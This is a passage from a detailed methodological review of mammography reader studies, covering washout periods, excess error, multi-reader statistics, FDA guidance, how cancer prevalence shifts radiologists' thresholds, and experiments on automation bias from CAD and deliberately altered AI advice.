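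Nobody seems to know how long the washout period has to be. Boone and colleagues found periods from two weeks to three years, and only one study gave a reason for its choice, which was anecdotal. In the only experiment devoted to memory, eight radiologists reread mammograms from their own clinical work after 14 to 36 months. Only one radiologist recognised a single mammogram, and then reported it incorrectly. This is reassuring about long gaps, but it is weak evidence about a four-week gap and a small set of mammograms with many striking cancers.

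Every reader should get a different random order in every session. Otherwise, fatigue always affects the same examinations, and runs of cancers may change how readers judge the next case. Willis (2012) concluded that junior doctors reading X-rays had most plausibly adjusted their thresholds in response to the results of previous tests. Prevalence, though, is a property of a whole list, so researchers who vary it have to keep the lists separate. It also makes sense to begin each list with some examinations that are left out of the analysis, so that readers can adjust.

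Radiologists also change their minds without AI. A repeat reading without AI, after the same washout period, measures how often this happens. Repeating the full set adds 50% more reading to a two-session study, but researchers can repeat only a random sample of the cases. Without a repeat reading, they may mistake ordinary changes of mind for the AI's influence.

### Excess error

Excess error is the error rate with wrong advice minus the error rate of unaided reading on the same cases. In this invented example, 12 radiologists read 40 cancers that the AI failed to mark, which gives 480 readings in each condition:

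| Reading | Cancers missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 144 | 30% |
| Without AI, repeated | 149 | 31% |
| With AI that marks nothing | 216 | 45% |

The excess error is 15 percentage points. Comparing the 45% with the radiologists' error rate on other cancers would be misleading, because cancers that an AI misses tend to be harder for people to detect.

Counting changed decisions can also mislead, because radiologists are sometimes inconsistent even without AI. Suppose that in 96 of 480 readings of cancer cases, the radiologist found the cancer without AI but missed it with AI, and that in 24 the opposite happened. If a repeat reading without AI also turned 40 finds into misses and 35 misses into finds, then many of the 96 misses probably reflect inconsistency rather than automation bias. The net increase in misses is 72 with AI, or 15% of the 480 readings, compared with 5,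 or 1%, in the repeat reading.

For commission errors, the calculation uses healthy women whom the AI wrongly marked. Researchers should report both figures, along with the change in errors when the advice is correct.

### Treating readers and cases as samples

If ten radiologists each read the same 100 cancers, they produce 1,000 readings per condition, but the readings aren't independent. One careless reader affects 100 of them, and one unusually faint cancer affects ten. Multi-reader multi-case analysis accounts for this by treating both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations, so the result applies to other radiologists and other women, not only those in the experiment.

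If every reader reads every case in both conditions, the standard error (SE) of the average AI effect follows approximately from:

SE² = V(readers)/R + V(cases)/N + V(rest)/(R × N)

R is the number of readers and N is the number of cases. V(readers) is how much the AI's effect varies from reader to reader, and V(cases) is how much it varies from case to case. V(rest) is the remaining variation, including inconsistency.

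Suppose the variance components for sensitivity are 0.0025 for readers, 0.04 for cases and 0.12 for residual error. With ten readers and 100 cancers, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. An analysis that treats all 1,000 pairs of readings as independent gives 1.3 points, so a chance difference can easily appear significant. Doubling the number of readers to 20 would reduce the correct figure to 2.4 points, and doubling the number of cancers to 200 instead would reduce it to 2.3. With 100 cancers, the standard error cannot fall below 2 points, however many readers take part.

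Not every reader has to read every case. Gallas and colleagues used a split-plot design, in which each of four groups of readers read its own group of cases. They ran five experiments with the resources needed for two fully crossed ones, in which every reader reads every case. They suggest that each reader read at least 20 cancers and 20 healthy women, and that all readers have similar workloads.

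Their scoring method is also worth copying. Radiologists first decided whether to recall the woman, then graded their suspicion on a 101-point scale for that decision. Sensitivity and specificity came from the recall decisions and the AUC came from the grades, so each reader's operating point lay exactly on that reader's ROC curve.

### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's current guidance dates from September 2022 and isn't binding. It recommends a multi-reader multi-case study, with unaided reading as the usual comparison and random allocation of readers, cases and conditions. Readers should resemble the people who will use the product. The main outcome should normally be the AUC or a related measure. Sensitivity and specificity should be secondary outcomes, based on explicit clinical decisions. Manufacturers should fix the outcomes, the scoring rules and the statistical analysis in advance.

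The FDA accepts enrichment, provided that researchers weigh its extent against the bias it may introduce. But the FDA sets no upper limit on prevalence in its guidance, and it doesn't ask manufacturers to test readers at more than one prevalence or to report excess error. A company could follow the guidance by testing readers on a single enriched set and reporting an average gain in AUC, without showing how the product affects recalls and missed cancers in screening.

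It also covers only software that directs attention to possible abnormalities. It excludes software that assesses how likely a lesion is to be cancer, systems that combine detection and diagnosis, and triage software. For example, the FDA (2021) classified the mammography system MammoScreen 2.0 as a combined system. *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR) still requires manufacturers of diagnostic software to show that it improves readers' performance in the intended population.

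The FDA takes these studies seriously. In April 2026 it refused to exempt several types of radiology AI from review before sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared in one product category over several years, each time partly because of the test methods or results.

### A two-by-two experiment

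A study can separate the effects of prevalence and AI only if radiologists read at both low and high prevalence, with and without AI at each. The table shows the sensitivities that such a factorial design could find. Its hypothetical readers have a d′ of 2 and a threshold, c, of 0.3 at low prevalence and −0.3 at high prevalence. Using the AI moves their threshold halfway towards the AI's own threshold of 0.4 and doesn't change their discrimination.

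| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low prevalence | 75.8% | 74.2% | −1.6 points |
| High prevalence | 90.3% | 82.9% | −7.4 points |
| Effect of prevalence | +14.5 points | +8.7 points | Interaction: −5.8 points |

The interaction is the AI's effect at high prevalence minus its effect at low prevalence. A study with only the two high-prevalence conditions would find that AI lowers sensitivity by 7.4 points, more than four times the loss at low prevalence. Because percentages are compressed near 100%, researchers should also compare thresholds and ROC curves before concluding that the AI's influence differs with prevalence.

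The same cancers should appear at both prevalences. One way is to divide 80 cancers into two halves, A and B. Ten radiologists read A in a low-prevalence list and B in a high-prevalence list, each with and without AI, while another ten do the reverse. Every radiologist then sees each cancer only twice. Each list has a core set of 40 cancers and 40 healthy women, and the low-prevalence list adds many more healthy women. The order of the four sessions should vary between radiologists.

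Radiologists should also read both lists in the same setting. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 test cases into normal clinical work at a prevalence of about 1%, and later had six of the 14 radiologists read them in a laboratory at 50%. This made low prevalence practical, but the setting changed along with the prevalence. That matters because the review by Boone and colleagues included two mammography studies that compared the two settings, and both found higher sensitivity and specificity in the clinic.

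Even in a good factorial design, readers may trust the same AI more in the high-prevalence list, because a larger share of its flags is correct there. The interaction between AI and prevalence then includes this difference in trust as well as the effect of readers' expectation of cancer. Separating the two would take further conditions, such as telling some readers how often the AI's flags are correct.

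The cost depends mostly on the low-prevalence list. The estimates are based on 20 radiologists paid $200 an hour and spending 30 seconds on each examination, and they exclude image collection, AI licences and analysis. The last column shows how far an ideal reader would move the threshold between the two lists, compared with the move when prevalence goes from 0.7% to 50%.

| Low prevalence | Examinations in the low list | Hours per reader | Total hours | Readers' pay | Share of full threshold shift |
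|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 5,714 | 97 | 1,931 | $386,000 | 100% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 35 | 693 | $139,000 | 79% |
| 5% | 800 | 15 | 293 | $59,000 | 59% |

A prevalence of 2% looks like a sensible compromise, because it gives almost four-fifths of the ideal shift with about a third of the reading. The long list needs many sittings, each preferably about as long as the 40-minute high-prevalence session, so that fatigue doesn't differ between the lists.

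Even this study might miss the interaction. With the variances used earlier, the design has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 5 points if the AI's effect on each reader and each cancer is otherwise the same in both lists. If those effects are unrelated between the lists, the interaction has to be about 11 points, nearly twice the size of the one in the example, for the same chance of detection.

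## How cancer prevalence changes reading without AI

Researchers can't tell how much AI changes reading in a test set enriched with cancers unless they know how much the extra cancers change it. The few experiments on this appear to contradict each other. Radiologists in Boston missed 30% of a group of cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in a test set where half the women had cancer. Readers in Pittsburgh were about equally accurate whether one chest image in five or one in fifty showed a lung nodule. Part of the conflict comes from the measures. The Boston researchers counted errors at the threshold radiologists used, while the Pittsburgh researchers calculated the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

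### The Boston experiment

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe assembled 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 from women who showed no sign of the disease for at least two more years. Screening had found some of the cancers. Radiologists had missed others, passing the mammograms as normal a year or two before the diagnosis, although the study's radiologist could see the lesions in hindsight.

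Over nine months, the researchers added these examinations, under invented names, to the batches that 14 breast radiologists read in their normal work. Only one radiologist read each examination in this phase. The additions raised cancer prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, and they learned that an examination was a test if they tried to file an abnormal report on it, but none reported recognising one before that. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 examinations in a laboratory.

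| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The difference in missed cancers is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms is not. The laboratory figures exclude examinations that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic, but including them does not change the pattern.

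The threshold became more lenient by 0.44 standard deviations, whereas an ideal reader with similar discrimination would have moved it by nearly 3. If only the threshold had moved, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the laboratory and flagged 34% of the healthy women. They missed fewer cancers and flagged fewer healthy women than that, so d′ rose.

The rise in d′ could be chance. Treating every reading as independent gives a standard error of about 0.30 for the change in d′ and 0.15 for the change in c, so the data show a shift in threshold much more clearly than an improvement in discrimination. Unequal spread can't explain the higher d′, because it would have made these more lenient readers look worse at discriminating.

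Whether women would benefit much from the laboratory way of reading depends on whether the improvement in discrimination was real. Among 10,000 women, 70 of them with cancer, the laboratory error rates would mean about 13 fewer missed cancers and 695 more false alarms than the clinic rates, or 55 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. If only the threshold shifted, there would be about 150 more false alarms for each extra cancer found. Abbey and colleagues estimate that a missed cancer is 162 times as bad as a false alarm. By that estimate, reading as the radiologists did in the laboratory would clearly be better for women, but a more lenient threshold alone would make almost no difference. These figures are rough, because the test cases were probably harder than ordinary ones.

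Evans and colleagues also looked at the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic. Each was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers. That isn't surprising, because if six readers each have an even chance of seeing a cancer, at least one will nearly always see it. It is more striking that seven of the 15 were found by all six readers, including a 10 mm group of calcifications in a 56-year-old woman whose breasts were not especially dense.

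### What else differed between the clinic and the laboratory

Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to low prevalence. They argue that any other cause would have to make radiologists miss more cancers when they believed they were doing their real job. Motivation would probably have made them miss fewer.

Pressure to limit recalls is one possible factor. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, mention Australian standards that ask services to keep recalls below 10% at a woman's first screen and below 5% at later ones. They suggest that readers may therefore be stricter in the clinic than in a test, where the limits don't apply. American radiologists work under different rules, but they too have reasons to avoid recalling healthy women, and those reasons disappear in a laboratory. Removing these pressures would shift the threshold in the same direction as high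 prevalence.

Reading time may also have differed. The laboratory session lasted about three hours, or just under two minutes per examination. If the radiologists normally read faster, the extra time could have improved their discrimination.

The six laboratory readers had made 41% of the clinical readings, so the two groups of readers only partly overlapped. Restricting the clinical data to those six gave the same pattern, but with much less statistical power. The images also had marks from computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that points out suspicious areas, so the experiment isn't strictly a test of reading without software. However, the marks can't easily explain a difference between two readings of the same images.

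Evans and colleagues did not think they could keep the setting the same, because radiologists would notice at once if 10% of their screening examinations showed cancer, and a laboratory list at 1% would need thousands of normal examinations. Gallas and colleagues did so by comparing two prevalences that were both far above the screening level, and their radiologists also became more lenient.

### The Pittsburgh chest experiments

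Fourteen readers in Pittsburgh looked for several abnormalities in chest images at five levels of prevalence. In 2003, the researchers reported no significant difference in AUC between the levels. *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) is a second analysis of the same data, on how confident the readers were that each abnormality was present. The table gives their average confidence ratings at the highest and lowest prevalence.

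| Abnormality | Prevalence | Rating when absent | Rating when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule | 21% → 2% | 15.4 → 20.1 | 52.6 → 57.6 |
| Interstitial lung disease | 28% → 3% | 17.4 → 21.1 | 34.8 → 38.8 |
| Pneumothorax (air outside the lung) | 21% → 2% | 4.7 → 6.0 | 59.8 → 61.7 |

The ratings rose by nearly the same amount whether or not the abnormality was present, so the gap between the two columns barely changed. This is why the AUC could stay the same even though the readers' behaviour shifted.

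Puzzlingly, readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer. For images without a nodule, 13 of the 14 readers showed this trend. Evans and colleagues cite the result as consistent with a shifting threshold, but the shift is in the opposite direction from the one they found and the one an ideal reader would make.

One possible reason is that a reader can rate a shadow 20 instead of 15 without wanting to act on it. In a list with hardly any nodules, a faint shadow may be among the most suspicious things the reader sees, and a reader who tries to use the whole scale will rate it higher. If so, the ratings are weak evidence of how many patients the same readers would have recalled.

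### The laboratory effect

The laboratory effect is the difference between reading for a study and reading for real patients. The Boston radiologists seemed to discriminate better in the laboratory. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) reports the opposite for mammography. Nine experienced radiologists each reread examinations they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. On average they had performed significantly better in the clinic, where they had also differed less from each other.

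Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in the 2008 study had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which may have helped the clinical readings. Another possible problem is that the clinical results came from the original reports. If researchers choose mostly cancers that the clinic found, the clinic's sensitivity is high from the start and a rereading will almost certainly look worse, but the rereading will look better if they choose many cancers that the clinic missed.

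The Sydney study by Soh and colleagues shows how strong this selection can be. Ten experienced readers each received 200 examinations that they had reported in the previous five years. The researchers aimed to include 10 cancers that the reader had found, 10 that the reader had missed but colleagues had caught, 20 false alarms and 160 correct negatives. Each reader's clinical sensitivity on these cancers was therefore about 50% by design. If every one of the cancers had an 80% chance of being seen at any reading, the reader would find about 80% of them the second time, even with no change in ability.

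The readers' overall accuracy tended to be higher in the test, apparently because they found more of the cancers, although the differences in sensitivity and specificity were not significant. Soh and colleagues warn that test sets may inflate sensitivity. Case selection could produce the same result, but specificity should then have risen too, because the sets probably also contained more false alarms than ordinary work. Instead, specificity changed little. The readers may also have become slightly more lenient.

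The study also measured how well each reader's test answers agreed with the original reports, using Kendall's W, which is 1 for perfect agreement. W was 0.72 when the readers worked in their usual reading rooms, 0.73 in a laboratory, and 0.69 without earlier mammograms. Another five readers who read the same set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77, so agreement in the test was close to the limit set by readers' ordinary inconsistency. That limit is low, though, because two unrelated readings give a W of 0.5, and a W of 0.72 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.44.

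With only five readers in both settings, the comparison of rooms is weak evidence, but it suggests that the laboratory effect depends less on the room than on readers knowing that the patients aren't waiting for a result. Recreating a clinical reading room for a study may therefore achieve little, while supplying earlier mammograms makes the readings somewhat more realistic.

A larger American study had less encouraging results. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, gave 83 radiologists sets of about 110 mammograms with either 15 or 30 cancers. The radiologists knew the sets contained extra cancers, but not how many. Across all the sets, radiologists' ranks on the test correlated only weakly with their ranks in the clinic (0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity).

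Radiologists' test and clinical performance correlated more strongly for sets with 15 hard-to-detect cancers, reaching 0.46 for sensitivity when the researchers judged the radiologists against an expert panel's recall decisions. For sets with 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero. Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that test sets reflect practice better when prevalence is low and the cancers are difficult, but the evidence is thin. In the harder of the two sets with 30 cancers, the correlation was about −0.5 among 15 radiologists. It is hard to believe that the best readers in the clinic are really the worst on such a test. The clinical figures were also noisy, because those for the first four sets were based on an average of only 26 cancers per radiologist.

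The same study compared sensitivity and specificity on the test mammograms with those of the original clinical readings, most of which were done by other radiologists. Sensitivity was similar, at 72% to 83% in the tests and 73% to 83% in the clinic. Specificity was 62% to 69% in the tests and 47% to 62% in the clinic. The participating radiologists averaged 91% specificity in their ordinary work, so the test sets must have contained many healthy women whom the original readers had recalled. Including so many of these women would by itself make a second reading look more specific than the first.

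The Boston design avoids this problem. The researchers chose the cases before either set of readings, so neither set could influence the choice. The result is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison with old clinical reports, although the design can't separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of setting.

In all the American studies, radiologists differed more from each other in tests than in practice. In the study by Miglioretti and colleagues, specificity ranged from 72% to 98% in the clinic and from 30% to 97% in the tests. This is probably because radiologists in a clinic share a sense of how many women to recall, whereas in a test each has to guess what the researchers want.

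### Telling readers what to expect

An enriched set can affect readers through the cancers they see or through what they expect to see. Researchers can isolate the effect of expectation by showing readers the same images with different descriptions. The experiments with radiologists described below all come from outside mammography.

In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (Reed, Ryan and colleagues, 2011), 22 experienced radiologists looked for lung nodules in 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. Each radiologist read the images twice. One group was told that nine images were abnormal and then that 15 were, another was told 15 and 22, and a third was told 15 in one reading and nothing in the other. These expectations had no significant effect on performance in the ROC analysis, but when radiologists expected more abnormalities,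 they looked at each image for longer and fixed their eyes on more points.

The ROC result does not show whether the threshold moved, and the lowest prevalence anyone was told was 30%, far above that in screening. The change in looking time may matter more when prevalence is low. People tend to give up a search sooner when targets are rare (Wolfe, 2022, *How one block of trials influences the next*). A radiologist who stops looking early can miss a cancer without ever judging it against a threshold.

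Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, studied CT colonography, a scan that shows the inside of the bowel. Thirteen trainee radiologists watched the same ten videos three times, in random order, and clicked when they saw a polyp, which five of the videos contained. Before each round, the researchers told the trainees that the videos came from a population with a prevalence of 20%, 50% or 80%.

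The trainees found 71% of the polyps when they expected 20%, 86% when they expected 50%, and 75% when they expected 80%. Fanshawe and colleagues are cautious about the difference between 20% and 50%, because it came mainly from two videos and did not continue at 80%. The average number of clicks per video rose from 0.75 at 20% to 0.93 at 50% and 0.97 at 80%. Expecting 20% rather than 50% could plausibly have had any effect from 38% fewer clicks to 6% more, so a very large effect is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. The videos also ran at a fixed speed, so trainees who expected more polyps couldn't spend longer looking for them.

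In a third experiment, *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists read one set of 47 chest X-rays with clinical histories that suggested different chances of disease. Higher expectations lowered specificity without significantly changing sensitivity. A clinical history may be more convincing than a percentage, but it also gives the reader information about the individual patient, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of expected prevalence alone.

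In all such experiments, participants may not believe the prevalence they are told. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes a non-medical search experiment by Lau and Huang, who varied the true prevalence and the stated prevalence independently. Errors depended on the true prevalence and not the stated one, possibly because people didn't believe what they were told. Another search experiment found that both the true and the stated prevalence mattered. A radiologist who is told that the prevalence is 20% and then sees an abnormality in every second image may also stop believing the researchers.

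### Feedback and the newer experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the Boston experiment with screening radiologists. The newer work is mostly about feedback and may help explain why the earlier results conflict.

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists. Participants saw each image of a white blood cell for two seconds and decided whether it was a blast cell, which can be a sign of leukaemia. Blast cells made up 50% of the first 120 images and 20% of the next 240. The researchers did not tell participants these percentages. Each participant did the task once with feedback after each answer and once without.

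With feedback, both groups became stricter when blast cells became rarer, though the professionals shifted less than the novices. Without feedback, neither group changed its threshold significantly. Prevalence had no effect on d′, except that professionals who started without feedback discriminated better at 20% prevalence than at 50%. Lyu and colleagues have no firm explanation for this exception.

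The result most relevant to enriched sets came from participants who did the feedback task first. That task ended at a prevalence of 20%, and they then went straight to 120 images at 50% prevalence without feedback. They kept their strict threshold throughout those images. A screening radiologist who joins a reader study similarly moves from a list with few cancers to one with many, without feedback. If radiologists behave like these participants, some enriched sets will shift their threshold less than one would expect from the prevalence.

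Wolfe found much the same when 803 people used an app to label pictures of skin lesions as melanomas or moles. With feedback, they were less willing to call a lesion a melanoma at a prevalence of 20% than at 50%, and they missed more melanomas. Without feedback the effect reversed, though not significantly. Lyu and colleagues describe simpler experiments in which the reversal is clear. When blue dots become rare among purple ones and nobody gives feedback, people start to call more of the ambiguous dots blue.

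The Pittsburgh ratings also changed in this direction. If those readers had neither feedback nor a reliable idea of the prevalence, they may have broadened what they counted as a suspicious shadow as real abnormalities became rarer. But clinicians can also shift their threshold without feedback when they know the prevalence. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of cells, participants who were told the prevalence before each block became stricter when it was low. Radiologists in the Boston clinic knew from experience that cancer was rare there, and they would almost certainly have noticed that it was common in the laboratory, where they saw 50 cancers in three hours.

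Feedback can also lower the threshold for reporting cancer too far. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, had participants search mammograms for cancers that rarely appeared. False feedback about missed cancers reduced misses but increased false alarms. When the false feedback covered both kinds of error, false alarms still increased and misses did not fall.

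### Threshold and discrimination considered separately

The two mammography experiments that varied real prevalence found about the same threshold shift for each doubling of the odds of cancer. In the Boston study, the odds doubled between six and seven times from clinic to laboratory, and c fell by 0.44, or about 0.07 per doubling. In the experiments by Gallas and colleagues, the odds doubled nearly three times and c fell by 0.21, also about 0.07 per doubling. The match may be partly luck, given the small samples and the change of setting in Boston.

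At that rate, a tenfold increase in the odds of cancer would lower a reader's threshold for calling a mammogram positive by about 0.23 standard deviations. For a reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 88%, sensitivity would rise to about 86% and specificity would fall to about 83%. An ideal reader with the same discrimination would lower the threshold five times as far.

Discrimination changes little with prevalence in most of the experiments, including those with chest images and blood cells. The stable AUC in Pittsburgh is therefore compatible with the extra misses in Boston. The main exception is the higher d′ in the Boston laboratory, which could be due to chance, longer reading or the change of setting.

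Researchers still disagree about the direction of the shift when readers get no feedback and don't know the prevalence. This matters for reader studies because many of them conceal the prevalence and withhold the diagnoses. Radiologists in two such studies with the same share of cancers could start from different thresholds, depending on how quickly they realised how common cancer was in the set.

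It is also unclear how much of the Boston effect would remain if the setting stayed the same. The Stockholm study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues can't settle this, because it compares study readings with the original clinical ones. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting test cases both into screening and into the assessment of recalled women, where cancer is much more common. Radiologists would then be doing real clinical work at both prevalences, though they would know that someone had already found each recalled woman's mammogram suspicious.

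## How wrong AI advice changes reading

Wrong AI advice does harm only to the extent that it adds to the errors readers would have made unaided. This increase is called the excess error. Some of the best-known experiments on AI in mammography did not include unaided reading, so they show that radiologists' answers follow the advice but not how large the excess error is. Experiments that do measure excess error suggest that it is largest when the software fails to mark a cancer.

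### Computer-aided detection

Before modern AI, screening readers used computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious areas without judging how likely they were to be cancer. In a British trial of one CAD system, ImageChecker, 50 readers each read 180 examinations with and without the marks. The marks did not significantly change average sensitivity or specificity.

The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the software had failed to mark. For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 examinations, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked only the wrong places on 11 of the cancer cases and nothing on another nine. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with CAD and found so few cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to read it without CAD, to see whether the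 cases were too hard.

| | Without CAD | With CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, correctly marked | 90% | 81% | −9 points |
| Cancers found, only wrong places marked | 66% | 53% | −13 points |
| Cancers found, nothing marked | 46% | 21% | −25 points |
| Healthy women not recalled | 86% | 90% | +4 points |

Readers with CAD missed 25 percentage points more of the unmarked cancers than readers without it, but some of this difference may come from the readers themselves, because the researchers could not assign them to the two groups at random. Readers with CAD also found 9 points fewer of the correctly marked cancers, and the correct marks are very unlikely to have caused that. If the 9 points reflect a less able or stricter group, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points. Experienced readers later judged six of the cancers to be practically invisible, but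 leaving these out reduces the difference on unmarked cancers only from 25 to 21 points.

The readers with CAD knew the software from the trial, where it had marked most of the cancers, and nobody told them it would do worse this time. In an earlier evaluation, ImageChecker had placed an average of about two marks per examination, so an examination without marks probably looked especially safe. Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and five of them thought the marks had been more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

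Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways missing marks could lead to missed cancers. Readers may have searched less thoroughly, or noticed an abnormality and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. They had instructions to look at the films before the marks, but this evidently did not prevent the problem.

Patient Care, a medical news outlet, describes another CAD experiment with a smaller effect. For cancers diagnosed within a year, CAD lowered sensitivity from 37.4% to 30.1% when the software had not marked the lesion, and barely changed it (82.7% to 83.1%) when it had.

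An average effect near zero can therefore combine a gain on some cases with a loss on others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for such a mixture in the data from the British trial. Among the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. Among the six most skilled readers, it lowered sensitivity for the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 percentage points (confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

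The second figure is probably too high. The researchers set the cutoff between the groups after seeing the effects, and the six best readers were chosen because they did well without CAD. Some of them were presumably lucky in that reading and would have done worse in a second one even without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this luck mattered much, because a reader's skill score, which also counted false alarms, was only weakly related to the share of cancers found.

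### Planted errors

Researchers who study newer AI often invent or alter its advice to control when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

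| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category, advice right | Correct category, advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had been reading for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

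Nobody read these mammograms without advice, so the excess error caused by wrong advice is unknown. The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. If they would have chosen the correct category 60% of the time on their own, correct advice added 20 points and wrong advice took away 40. If they would have done so only 40% of the time, correct advice added 40 points and wrong advice took away 20. Any difference in difficulty between the two groups of mammograms also affects the gap.

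A reader who chooses the wrong category may still make the right decision. A woman whose mammogram is placed in category 4 instead of 5 will still have a biopsy, but a change from category 4 to 2 could leave a cancer untreated. Wrong AI advice can also affect the decision without changing the category. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with trainee radiologists. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees identified the correct category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed what they would do with the patient to fit the estimate.

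A larger experiment had much the same result. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, recruited 92 radiologists, about two-thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each judged both breasts on 15 mammograms online, with a supposed AI suggestion for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, four too high and four too low. Six of these were off by one category and the other two by two categories. The radiologists made the right decision 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

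Following the AI was a sensible strategy on average in this experiment. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right 73% of the time, whereas the radiologists were right 64% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong in 70% of cases. Wrong advice did harm because they tended to follow the AI, but simply telling them to trust it less could have made their results worse.

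This experiment had no separate unaided reading, but the AI's suggestions stayed hidden until the radiologist clicked a button. Radiologists looked at them in 84% of the tasks. When they didn't look, they were right 61% of the time. If that were a fair estimate of their unaided accuracy, correct advice would have raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and wrong advice would have lowered it by 33. The 61% estimate is probably too high, because correct decisions without AI came mostly from mammograms that were plainly normal or abnormal. Wrong advice therefore probably lowered accuracy by less than 33 points.

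Radiologists who resisted a wrong AI suggestion spent 89 seconds on the mammogram, compared with an average of 79. The extra time may have helped them notice the error, or disagreeing with the AI may take longer.

The conditions were also very different from those in a screening unit. Participants used their own computers, some perhaps with small screens, and more than half normally read fewer than ten mammograms a week. Such readers may rely on advice more than people who read mammograms all day.

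In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms three times: first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. Half the cases were malignant and the sessions were at least a month apart, according to AuntMinnieEurope's news report *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

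When the radiologist saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct first answer to match it in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%.

The 36.1% is an upper limit on the excess error, because radiologists sometimes choose the same wrong category without any advice. The 33.9% is more informative, since each radiologist had given the correct answer moments earlier. The two rates are surprisingly close, so deciding first gave these radiologists little protection against advice only one category away from their own answer.

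### Why heatmaps helped in Milan and not online

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also tested explanations of the AI's suggestions, which made no significant difference. One group of radiologists saw only the suggestion, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a bar chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass. The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, usually before looking at the suggestion. They opened the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

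The order of the sessions may explain much of the contradiction. In Milan, heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and worked with the AI once. By then they may have known the cases better or become warier of the advice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues assigned radiologists to groups at random, so practice could not favour any one type of AI explanation. The Milan effect is also smaller after statistical adjustment. For advice shown first, the raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.38, while AuntMinnieEurope reports an adjusted figure of 0.56.

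In the online experiment, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand around the area most likely to look abnormal. In Milan, an AI model generated them, and the researchers altered only its recommendations. If the heatmaps still reflected the original result, a radiologist could have seen a bright patch over a tumour beside a recommendation that was too low, which would have been a clue that the recommendation was wrong. A real error would not produce this mismatch, because the heatmap and the recommendation come from the same calculation. An AI that overlooks a tumour will usually leave that part of the heatmap dark.

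The online experiment could have missed a modest benefit from heatmaps. Its 92 radiologists were split into seven groups, including four for a separate test. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 13 people and made about 100 decisions with wrong advice. That is enough to detect a halving of errors but not a small improvement.

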